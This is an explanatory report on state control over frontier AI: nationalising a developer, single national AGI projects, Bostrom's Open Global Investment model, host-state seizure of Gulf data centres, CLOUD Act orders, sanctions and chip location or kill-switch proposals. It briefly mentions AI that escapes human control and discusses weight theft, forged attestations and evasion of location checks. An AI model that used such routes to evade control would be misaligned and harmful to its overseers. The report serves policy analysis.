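If Congress authorised the US government to take over a developer like Anthropic, officials would need the weights, the keys that decrypt them, chips and power to keep Claude running. To develop better models, they would also need researchers willing to work for them.

| Needed | What an order can secure | What an order cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and software | Copies held by the developer and its cloud providers | Sole possession, if others already have copies |
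| Keys | Handover by the people who have access | A key that someone has destroyed |
| Chips | Existing machines in the country | Future chips, most of which are made in Taiwan |
| Power | Priority for a site and continued output from existing plants | New power stations at short notice |
| Staff | Secrecy and limits on work for foreign rivals | Willing, inventive work |

Officials would have to secure the keys quickly. If an employee deleted the only key before officials arrived, the encrypted weights would be useless, and punishing the employee in court would not recover them. A developer might also require several people to approve each use of a key, and the state would then need all of them to cooperate. The surest source would be a running machine, where the weights are already decrypted, provided that nobody shut it down first and confidential computing did not block access.

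Anthropic rents most of its machines, so taking over the company would give the government its rental contracts but not the chips themselves, which would require a second order. If Amazon or Google refused to continue those contracts, the government would need power over them too.

A fairly small team could keep an existing model answering questions for months, because the weights do not change by themselves. Improving it depends on knowledge that researchers may never have written down, such as which experiments failed and why. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so the US government could not force these researchers to stay. China has more ways to keep its experts in the country, though they could still do mediocre work. News reports in March 2025 said that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

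OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. Employees might react differently to a government takeover in wartime, when many would have patriotic reasons to stay and fewer rivals could hire them.

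This obstacle may shrink. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. If they could do this, a state that seized the weights and chips would need far fewer willing researchers.

### The case for a single state-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a national AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to start one by 2027 or 2028, as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He argued that private companies cannot protect model weights from Chinese spies or responsibly decide how to use superintelligence, and that a secure American lead would leave time to solve safety problems before China caught up.

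*Soft Nationalization* treats Aschenbrenner's plan as complete nationalisation, which it considers legally and politically unlikely. But Aschenbrenner also allowed for a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. The two sides disagree less about ownership than about whether the leading American developers would have to merge into one project.

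Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for merging Western AGI projects into one. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so rivals would attack it sooner and with greater effort. If it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also require strong security from several companies without merging them, so security is a weaker reason for a takeover.

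A state-led project would put decisions in the hands of elected leaders, at least formally. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for such democratic control. According to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. A project that must hide its work from foreign spies will probably hide much of it from legislators too.

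Supporters also hope to end the race between American companies, which may neglect safety to release models first. If each attempt to build AGI carries some risk of producing a system nobody can control, fewer projects mean fewer chances of that happening. Forethought agrees that merging projects would reduce racing but thinks the effect might be modest. Regulation could slow competing companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine each other's systems and want to look responsible.

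### The case against it

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. When developers compete, each employs people who understand advanced AI well enough to notice wrongdoing elsewhere, and each has a reason to sell its best models to the public. A single project could keep its best models for itself, and its closeness to the president could make a coup easier.

Careful design could reduce this danger. For example, the project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought warns that such rules would be easier to abandon than competition, because they would depend on government policy and the project could survive without following them. It concludes, with much uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

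R Street also expects nationalisation to slow innovation, because officials would choose which technical ideas receive support. It worries, too, that a government that partly owned the main AI companies could influence their models' output on politics. The U.S. Steel case suggests that this risk can arise without full ownership.

A national project could also provoke the countries it was meant to outpace. Pooling American chips might increase the US lead and let the project slow down later for safety. But Forethought notes that China could respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the project's model weights or blockading Taiwan. A takeover would also strengthen Chinese analysts' view that Washington will not let private values override national security. According to the Cairo Review, they already see the Pentagon dispute as evidence of this.

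Security and safety rules can apply to several companies, so neither security nor safety is a convincing reason to give one organisation all the power. The case for a merger would be stronger if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe that regulation could not prevent. A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, considers a monopoly run by several countries, partly to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

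### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AGI development in private companies that investors around the world can own. In his Open Global Investment model, a government such as that of the United States would still regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but it would give up the option of taking them over. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Bostrom describes the model as close to the present situation and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

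Bostrom argues that this would share the benefits more widely than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92.

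That comparison measures share ownership, which can differ from voting power. In Bostrom's illustrative example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all of them in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but this would give the founders less reason to agree.

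Bostrom takes the risk of expropriation seriously, because a hugely profitable company that is vital to national security would be tempting to seize. His safeguards work in several ways:

- Officials would promise not to nationalise the company, ideally in laws and treaties.
- Wealthy and powerful people at home and abroad would own shares and lose money in a takeover.
- The company would keep some data centres and copies of its weights in other countries, so the host government could not capture everything.
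- Several foreign countries would have cryptographic keys that could jointly stop the company's American data centres.

For the last of these, each country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. Suppose nine countries took part and the machines needed four messages. The machines would keep running if five countries withdrew, but would stop if a sixth did. No single country could shut down the company, but six together could stop its machines if a state seized it.

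These technical safeguards would make a takeover less rewarding but would not necessarily prevent it. A government that captured one usable copy of the weights could run the model on other chips, even if more copies existed abroad. It might also be able to remove the shutdown mechanism from machines in its possession. Keeping weights in more countries would create more places to steal them from. The US government also seems unlikely to let foreign states switch off data centres that its own military might use.

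The explainer *Open Global Investment* covers other objections, with Bostrom's replies. Critics doubt that the United States could make a binding promise not to seize the company, and note that China restricts foreign investment. Bostrom replies that these objections affect how likely governments are to adopt the model, not whether it would be desirable. He adds that strong demand for American financial products shows that investors still trust US commitments. But the United States has reason to honour its bonds because it will need to borrow again. It would have less reason to protect AGI investors if seizing the company gave it a lasting advantage over everyone else.

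Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom's model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the danger to humanity. Bostrom replies that it may be wrong to punish people financially for following existing incentives. He accepts higher taxes, but not rates close to 100 per cent. Other critics say that the model does little about misuse or AI that escapes human control. Bostrom answers that governments could add rules for both. He expects that if AI advanced very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow and officials might need to work inside the company, possibly in a public-private partnership. That would bring his model close to the soft nationalisation that investors would want protection from.

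## What can a country do with foreign-owned data centres on its soil?

A host state can shut down a foreign-owned data centre in an afternoon and occupy it within a day. Whether it also gets a working AI model depends mainly on who holds the encryption keys. After a seizure, the site would become harder to run every month, because chips fail and the spare parts come from abroad. This matters most in the Gulf, where American companies are building very large AI sites. So far, Iranian drones have done far more damage to data centres there than any host government has.

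### The means available to a host state

Under the territorial principle of international law, a state has authority over conduct on its own soil. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that control also depends on the state's power to enforce this authority and on the company's cooperation.

Police can enter the building. In September 2019 hundreds of German officers raided CyberBunker, a data centre that a Dutch businessman ran in a former NATO bunker, and took away its servers. Courts can order a company's local subsidiary to hand over data, close an account or freeze its assets. Regulators can suspend the licence to operate, which forces a company that obeys the law to stop serving customers even without a raid.

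A state can also cut the electricity. On 1 March 2026, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. The fire department shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators. According to the company's status page (AWS 2026), it was still waiting for permission to restore power about five hours later. This was routine firefighting, but officials in a dispute with Amazon could cut the power in the same way. A milder option is to order telecommunications carriers to disconnect the site. The machines keep running, but nobody outside can reach them, and the state can reverse the order within minutes.

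Detaining staff puts pressure on the company, but it works only if someone can do what the state wants. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president because WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, had not handed over messages for a drug investigation. WhatsApp said it did not have them, and a court freed him the next day. Russia had more success in 2021, when Google and Apple removed an opposition voting app, reportedly after officials threatened to prosecute their local employees. The companies were able to remove the app. A technician in Abu Dhabi who has never had access to a model's keys cannot hand them over, though the threat might persuade a colleague abroad to do so.

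Finally, the state can expropriate the business, or it can appoint its own managers without changing the ownership, as Russia did with the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg in July 2023. A new manager at a data centre would control the payroll and the building, but the cloud provider could still cancel the site's accounts from its headquarters.

### What the owner can claim afterwards

Many countries have signed investment treaties that protect each other's companies. A typical treaty allows expropriation only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with prompt payment of the market value. The owner can take a claim to international arbitrators without relying on the host's courts. If the owner wins and the state does not pay, the owner can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's commercial property there.

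Arbitrators usually award money and rarely order a state to return what it took, and cases are slow. Venezuela took over three of ConocoPhillips' oil projects in 2007. A tribunal awarded the company about $8.7 billion in 2019, and a review committee upheld the award only in January 2025. If a case over seized AI chips took as long, the chips would be obsolete long before the award.

Investment treaty coverage is also patchy. The United States has had a treaty with Bahrain since 2001, but as of 2025 it had none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. An American company investing in either country would need to do so through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with it, or rely on its contracts. Treaties also give owners little protection when a third country does the damage. For losses in war, they commonly promise foreign investors only the same treatment as local ones, unless the host's own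 forces took the property or destroyed it needlessly.

### A seizure, worked through

Suppose a government occupies a data centre where an American cloud provider runs a closed model for an American developer. Officers secure the doors, the control room and the local staff. The provider's engineers abroad would probably notice within minutes. They could use the control plane to stop the machines, cancel local accounts and withdraw the disks' encryption keys.

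The government could prevent a remote shutdown by cutting the data centre's outside connections before its officers went in. But the machines might need those connections for sign-in checks and decryption keys. If so, some would run until their next restart and others would stop sooner. The government would therefore have to decide in advance whether a remote shutdown was a greater risk than losing those services.

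A government that seized a data centre would certainly get the building, the cooling equipment and the chips, but keeping the chips working would be harder. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. If every fault had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 9 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would lose about 3,000 a year. The real number would be lower, because a restart fixes some faults and technicians can take parts from broken machines. Even so, the number of working chips would fall if the government had no supplier of replacements.

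Local technicians could replace parts, but the engineers who maintain the provider's software mostly work elsewhere. The developer would stop updating the model, so it would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Whether the government could use the model would depend on how the developer had protected the weights. If the weights were readable on site, with keys stored there or from a running machine's memory, specialists could copy them and the government could run the model elsewhere, even after returning the building.

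If the developer kept the keys abroad and used confidential computing, the officers would get only an encrypted file. The model might keep answering requests until the next restart, when the developer's key server would not release the key.

| Power | Weights readable on site | Keys abroad and memory encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes |
| Copy | Yes, in a form it can run | Only the encrypted file |
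| Alter | Yes, by retraining or new instructions | No, though it can install a different model |
| Direct | Yes | Only by blocking users, and only until the machines stop |

Physical attacks on the chips weaken this protection, and they would help a host country most before an open seizure. A host that secretly tampered with one server could present a forged attestation while relations were still good and receive the key without anyone noticing. Once soldiers were in the building, the developer would no longer trust any machine there, so a forged attestation would not obtain the key.

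Even without access to the developer's model, the government would have many advanced chips. It could wipe the machines and run an open-weight model on them.

### The Gulf campuses

The largest of the Gulf projects is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati AI company G42. The plan is for 5 gigawatts of capacity on a 26-square-kilometre site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). G42 is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, which will have 1 gigawatt of capacity and cost about $30 billion. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. In October, G42's data centre division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year.

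This division of work would matter if the UAE seized the data centre. An Emirati company would already have staff in the building who knew its power and cooling systems, while the American operators would presumably run the control plane. What the UAE gained would depend on which model weights OpenAI stored there and where it kept the encryption keys.

Saudi Arabia is working through Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. American cloud companies are also building their own facilities there. As of October, Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November, and Amazon planned to provide up to 50 megawatts in the country's first AI zone by 2028.

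The United States controls the supply of chips to all these sites. In 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in July has since moved the UAE into the group of countries that includes close US allies. The UAE government and approved companies can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence.

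The approval covers only named organisations, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The UAE has promised to protect sensitive US technology from diversion to others, and an American export control officer stationed in the country works with the authorities against smuggling networks. G42 and its cloud company, Core42, will lose their approved status in early April 2027 if they "fail to become U.S. companies", according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), and the rule does not define that phrase. They would then have to seek BIS approval again.

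Skadden also notes that UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive the chips without a licence. This gives the government less reason to seize anyone else's machines. If it obtained a foreign model's weights, it could already have its own machines to run them.

These terms mostly concern who receives the chips and where they go afterwards, and they do not stop local police from entering a data centre. The United States could attach further conditions to exported chips, including limits on who may rent them through the cloud, but Tan notes that it has not historically used this authority. Its main response to a seizure would be to refuse to export more chips to that country.

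### Who depends on whom?

Analysts disagree about who holds the stronger position. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Saudi Arabia's chip licence "may be ephemeral", since the United States can revoke it for a particular product or user. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) adds that buying from AMD or Qualcomm instead of Nvidia would not help, because those chips need the same American approval.

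Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks the Gulf is slowly gaining autonomy. It has cheap energy and plenty of capital, and it can use open-weight models without anyone's permission. He also thinks the Gulf and the American cloud companies are locked into depending on each other, which would make a complete reversal of US policy hard to imagine. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sees this dependence as a danger, and has long argued that American companies should not build AI data centres in the Middle East because this makes the United States rely on other countries for something vital to its economy and security.

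Which side had more leverage in a dispute would probably depend on its timing. The United States controls chips it has not yet shipped, while the host state controls the ones already installed. A Gulf government would gain most by seizing a site just after a large delivery. Its position would then weaken as the chips aged, unless China or another supplier could replace them.

The UAE also has a lot to lose in the United States. The Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42 is expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts, and the UAE has promised to match investment in its own data centres with investment in American ones. If the UAE seized an American company's machines, the US government could freeze these assets at once. Saudi Arabia also has investments at risk, but a host state that owned little in the United States and had a Chinese supplier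 would have less to lose.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran showed in 2026 that a third country can stop a data centre without the consent of its host or owner. In early March, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS confirmed the strikes on its status page, and AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

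AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and network connections. It designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone. In the UAE a second zone failed about 17 hours after the first, and the storage service began to fail with it. Ride-hailing companies, payment companies and several large banks reported disruption. AWS lengthened its recovery estimates as it learned more.

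| Date in 2026 | What AWS reported | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Fire and loss of power in one UAE zone | Several hours |
| 2 March | Drone damage to two UAE sites and one in Bahrain | At least a day, then "prolonged" |
| 30 April | UAE region unreliable; Bahrain region unavailable after a second zone failed that month | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in Bahrain, or only in one UAE zone, beyond recovery | UAE update in the coming months; Bahrain update in early 2027 |

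The April date comes from *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from MongoDB, a database company whose customers used both regions. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) dates the final notices to 15 September. AFP also reported them, in *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026). AWS wrote that most customers had already moved elsewhere. Customers in Bahrain had several weeks to move, between the first damage in March and the loss of the second zone in April.

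Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there. AWS declined to comment. In late March the Guards listed 18 companies, including G42, as potential targets. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region against giving land, energy or money to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran.

Construction across the Gulf has continued despite higher insurance costs. According to Reuters, as cited by EnterpriseAM, the UAE is considering spreading the later phases of its campus across the country so that one attack would disable less of it. Guards and fences offer little protection against missiles. Operators can jam drones, hang nets or build underground, but Winter-Levy warns that stronger defences make the sites less profitable.

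### Would rivals sabotage AI data centres?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would attack each other's AI projects for a different reason. They think no major state could safely let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. A threatened state would therefore spy on the rival's project, then secretly damage its training runs, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect each side to hold back because it knows the other could do this. They call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

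The strikes in the Gulf support part of this argument, because fairly cheap weapons disabled modern data centres for months. The strikes are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because Iran was already at war and gave a military reason for its choice of target, and the Gulf states could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A country would also find it hard to disable a finished model through sabotage, because the developer can keep copies at many sites and an attacker would have to hit nearly every one with enough chips to run it. For an American model, that would mean attacking the American mainland. Most AWS customers in the Gulf recovered by moving to other regions, and a developer with spare capacity could do the same.

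Defenders of the theory can reply that training a new model, or running millions of copies of an old one, still needs very large sites that are hard to hide. Bombing those sites could slow a rival by months or years. This makes the threat more credible against a model still in training than against one already in use, so the attacker would have to strike early, when it could be least certain how close its rival was to superintelligence.

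### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another, under the law of the state that owns the data. Estonia, which fears losing its records in a Russian attack, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre there since 2019. Under the agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, and its courts and police may not search or seize the equipment or the data. This protection resembles that of a diplomatic mission, although the servers are in an ordinary data centre.

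The war has made data embassies more attractive in the Gulf. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a company like Amazon can move its work to another country after an attack, but a state that runs its own servers may have nowhere to move its work. He said the Emiratis had been "at the forefront of the conversation", but no Gulf state had a data embassy by October 2026. Host countries may hesitate to accept sensitive work that they cannot inspect.

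Gulf states have also offered to host data under foreign law. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies foreign customers' own national law to data they store there. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments run data centres in the country under their own law. If Saudi Arabia gave an American AI site this status, Saudi police would need American consent to enter.

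A determined government could still send police into a data embassy. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice-president to whom Mexico had granted asylum. Embassies have some of the strongest protection in international law, yet Mexico could only break off relations and sue. The host of a data embassy can also cut its power from outside, without entering the building.

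Inviolability does give a host country more to lose by interfering. Luxembourg promotes itself as a safe place for data and has no dispute with Estonia, so it would lose far more than it gained by breaking its promise. A Gulf host in a dispute with Washington might decide differently. A foreign state can protect itself better by encrypting its data, holding the keys at home and keeping another copy elsewhere. Estonia runs its main databases at home, so if Luxembourg seized the servers, Estonia would lose only a backup.

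## How far does a provider's home government reach abroad?

A home government can order its companies to hand over a customer's data, or to stop serving a customer, even when the machines are in another country. The United States has the longest reach because American companies run a large share of the data centres in other countries. Washington has also considered using chips that report their location or stop working on command, but most of that technology does not yet exist.

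### Orders to hand over data

In 2013 US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to produce them, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not cover data held abroad. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. Under the Act, a provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States.

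The U.S. Department of Justice argues in *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* that the Act gave investigators no new authority and only restored the practice before 2016. The Department adds that many other countries have the same rule. In 2025, for example, an Ontario court upheld an order for the French cloud company OVHcloud to produce data stored in Europe, on the ground that the company also did business in Canada. A European provider with offices abroad can therefore face the same kind of demand as an American one.

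Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, investigators can get a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, which in many investigations needs no judge's approval. To get the contents of stored files without telling the customer, they need a court warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime.

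A data order gives the government only one of the four powers, copying. The order could probably cover model weights, although Congress wrote the law with emails and documents in mind. Suppose a French developer keeps its weights on an AWS server in Paris, and US prosecutors suspect that the developer stole them from an American competitor. If a judge found probable cause, AWS might have to hand over the weights. But the warrant would not let prosecutors make AWS retrain the model or close the developer's service, and they could not demand the weights just because the model was good.

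If the developer holds the only key to encrypted data, AWS can give the government only an unreadable file. The CLOUD Act does not solve this problem, as the Justice Department conceded in a white paper summarised in HSF Kramer's *US DOJ Issues White Paper Addressing CLOUD Act* (2019). The Act also lets the United States sign agreements under which each country's police can send orders directly to the other's providers. These agreements must be "encryption neutral", so they cannot require a provider to be able to decrypt data.

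### How a provider can object

The CLOUD Act gives providers one specific ground for objecting to an order that conflicts with foreign law. The provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court weighs the American interest in the investigation against the foreign government's interest in preventing disclosure. It also considers the penalties the provider might face, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the information another way. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but normally need not hand it over.

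A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States in force and gives providers similar rights to object. As of 2025, Britain and Australia had such agreements and the European Union did not. So a provider could use this ground to protect a customer in Manchester but not one in Munich, even though EU data protection law restricts disclosure to foreign courts. To protect the Munich customer, the provider would have to rely on older principles of comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. The Justice Department expects courts to apply a similar balancing test to comity claims, according to Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act*.

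The difference also affects secrecy. A provider may tell a qualifying government about an order concerning one of that country's nationals or residents, even when a court has forbidden the provider to tell the customer. This exception does not cover the German government. Prosecutors have instructions to ask a business for its data before they go to its cloud provider, but not if this would compromise the investigation, so the instructions help a company under suspicion less than an ordinary one.

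On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that this had never happened, and that Microsoft examines each request and contests those it considers unfounded. ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* calls the hearing the watershed of the European debate, because it put on record that storing data in France does not put it beyond American law. Lawyers already knew this, since Congress had settled the point in 2018, but the testimony made it harder for French officials to buy an American service on the assumption that storing data in France would protect it.

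### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

When the US government puts a person or company on its sanctions list, American companies generally may not provide services to them without a licence. The government does this under the emergency economic powers described earlier and needs no court order. It can therefore stop a system for a listed customer and, by choosing whom to list, has some power to direct who may use it, but sanctions do not give it a copy of anything. A listed developer could lose access to its own weights if it stored them only with an American cloud provider.

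In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. The AP report, which PBS published as *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, also said that other contractors and charities had cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets.

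Microsoft disputes part of this account. It told Danish media in a statement that it had been in contact with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the case and asked for a correction, but maintains that the ICC made the decisions about user access.

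In both versions of events, Khan lost his account because of the sanctions and the rest of the court kept its service, but the versions differ over who disconnected him. *Life under sanctions* describes how heavily the court relies on American technology for its daily work, so if the court disconnected him, it may have wanted to protect everyone else's access. In that case, a sanction on one official could make an institution remove that person itself, without the supplier having to refuse service. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

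### A refinery in India

Two months after the AP report, Microsoft cut off a customer because of European Union sanctions. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Nayara lost its Microsoft email and its access to data on Microsoft's systems. Neither India nor the United States, Microsoft's home country, had sanctioned the company.

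Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July. It said it had paid for its licences in full and that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of EU sanctions that did not apply in India. Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled on the merits, and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU.

The case shows that governments other than the provider's home state can also reach a deployed system. Microsoft is American, but it has subsidiaries, staff and large revenues in Europe, so European regulators can punish it for serving a prohibited customer. The case also shows how a host state can push back, since Nayara could sue in a local court and Microsoft had a large Indian business to protect. A small country might not be able to offer its companies either advantage. Even so, Nayara lost its service for about a week, which is long enough to do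 serious harm if a customer depends on an AI system to run a plant.

### How many data centres are within reach?

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often foreign governments could use such orders. In 2024 they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries. They started by putting one standard question about "sovereign compute projects" to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked its sources by hand. They recorded 775 existing or planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States, and noted which company operated each one. Since few projects publish their computing capacity, they used investment as a rough substitute.

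| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate less than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because their projects tend to be much larger. Among projects with a known operator, they account for about three-quarters of the value. Outside China, Chinese companies operate only about 1 per cent of the total. Richardson and colleagues also found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed its chips.

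Richardson and colleagues combine these results with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, the US government has some legal claim over about 76 per cent of the total. They warn that this rough figure may be too high, because Chinese projects are underreported and probably have few American operators. It could also be too low, because many operators are unknown.

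The 76 per cent figure measures legal reach, and actual control may be smaller. The study counts a company as an operator if it runs the building or provides the cloud service, and its list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own machines. An order to Equinix could stop those machines but would not normally produce a copy of what is on them. An order to AWS, which also runs the software, could do both. The host state's law may also forbid the company to comply, as EU law sometimes does.

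A separate Oxford census by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu covered nine large public cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. Nine of those countries had only hardware suited to inference. Most of the chips came from Nvidia. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as independent if independence means that domestic companies own the data centres on a country's soil, and even these countries may depend on foreign chips. The census leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates what some countries have.

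### Tracking and disabling chips

Those chips could let the United States reach data centres that no American company operates. Export controls now apply mainly at the time of sale. If a chip could prove where it was, officials could check whether a buyer had moved it to a forbidden country. If they could also disable it remotely, they could stop a system abroad without the help of the cloud provider or the host state.

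*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposals of this kind on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative, and location checks rate fairly well. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

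Ansari judges that a software version of this check needs engineering work but no new research. A version built into the hardware, with strong protection against tampering, still needs research. A relay station cannot make a distant chip seem closer, since it only adds delay. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could presumably put it in another machine near the trusted server. Researchers have already extracted comparable keys from server processors, so the check would work more reliably against casual smugglers than against states.

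Remote disabling is much less advanced. In the most detailed design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each control a piece of essential logic. Each circuit has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works and can be refilled only with a signed licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the logic it controls and the chip stops working properly. A chip would need about 10,000 of these circuits, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which is at most half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. A milder design would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

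The circuits are small, but nobody has built a working prototype for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Chips already installed would not gain the feature. He judges that remote disabling still needs technical research and is politically speculative, since many states will refuse to depend on a switch held by another government. Some designers suggest requiring several governments to approve a licence jointly, but nobody has worked out the details.

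If a remote switch worked, the United States could disable the chips in a seized data centre, in addition to refusing to supply new ones. However, the switch could only stop those chips, and the model's weights could still run on others.

### Nvidia, China and Congress

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. As introduced, it would require exporters of advanced AI chips to build in location checks within six months of its passage and to report diverted chips. The Commerce and Defense departments would study further mechanisms, but the bill did not itself require an off-switch. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks. When Ansari surveyed the export controls in force in April 2026, they still had no built-in way to verify where a chip went after its sale.

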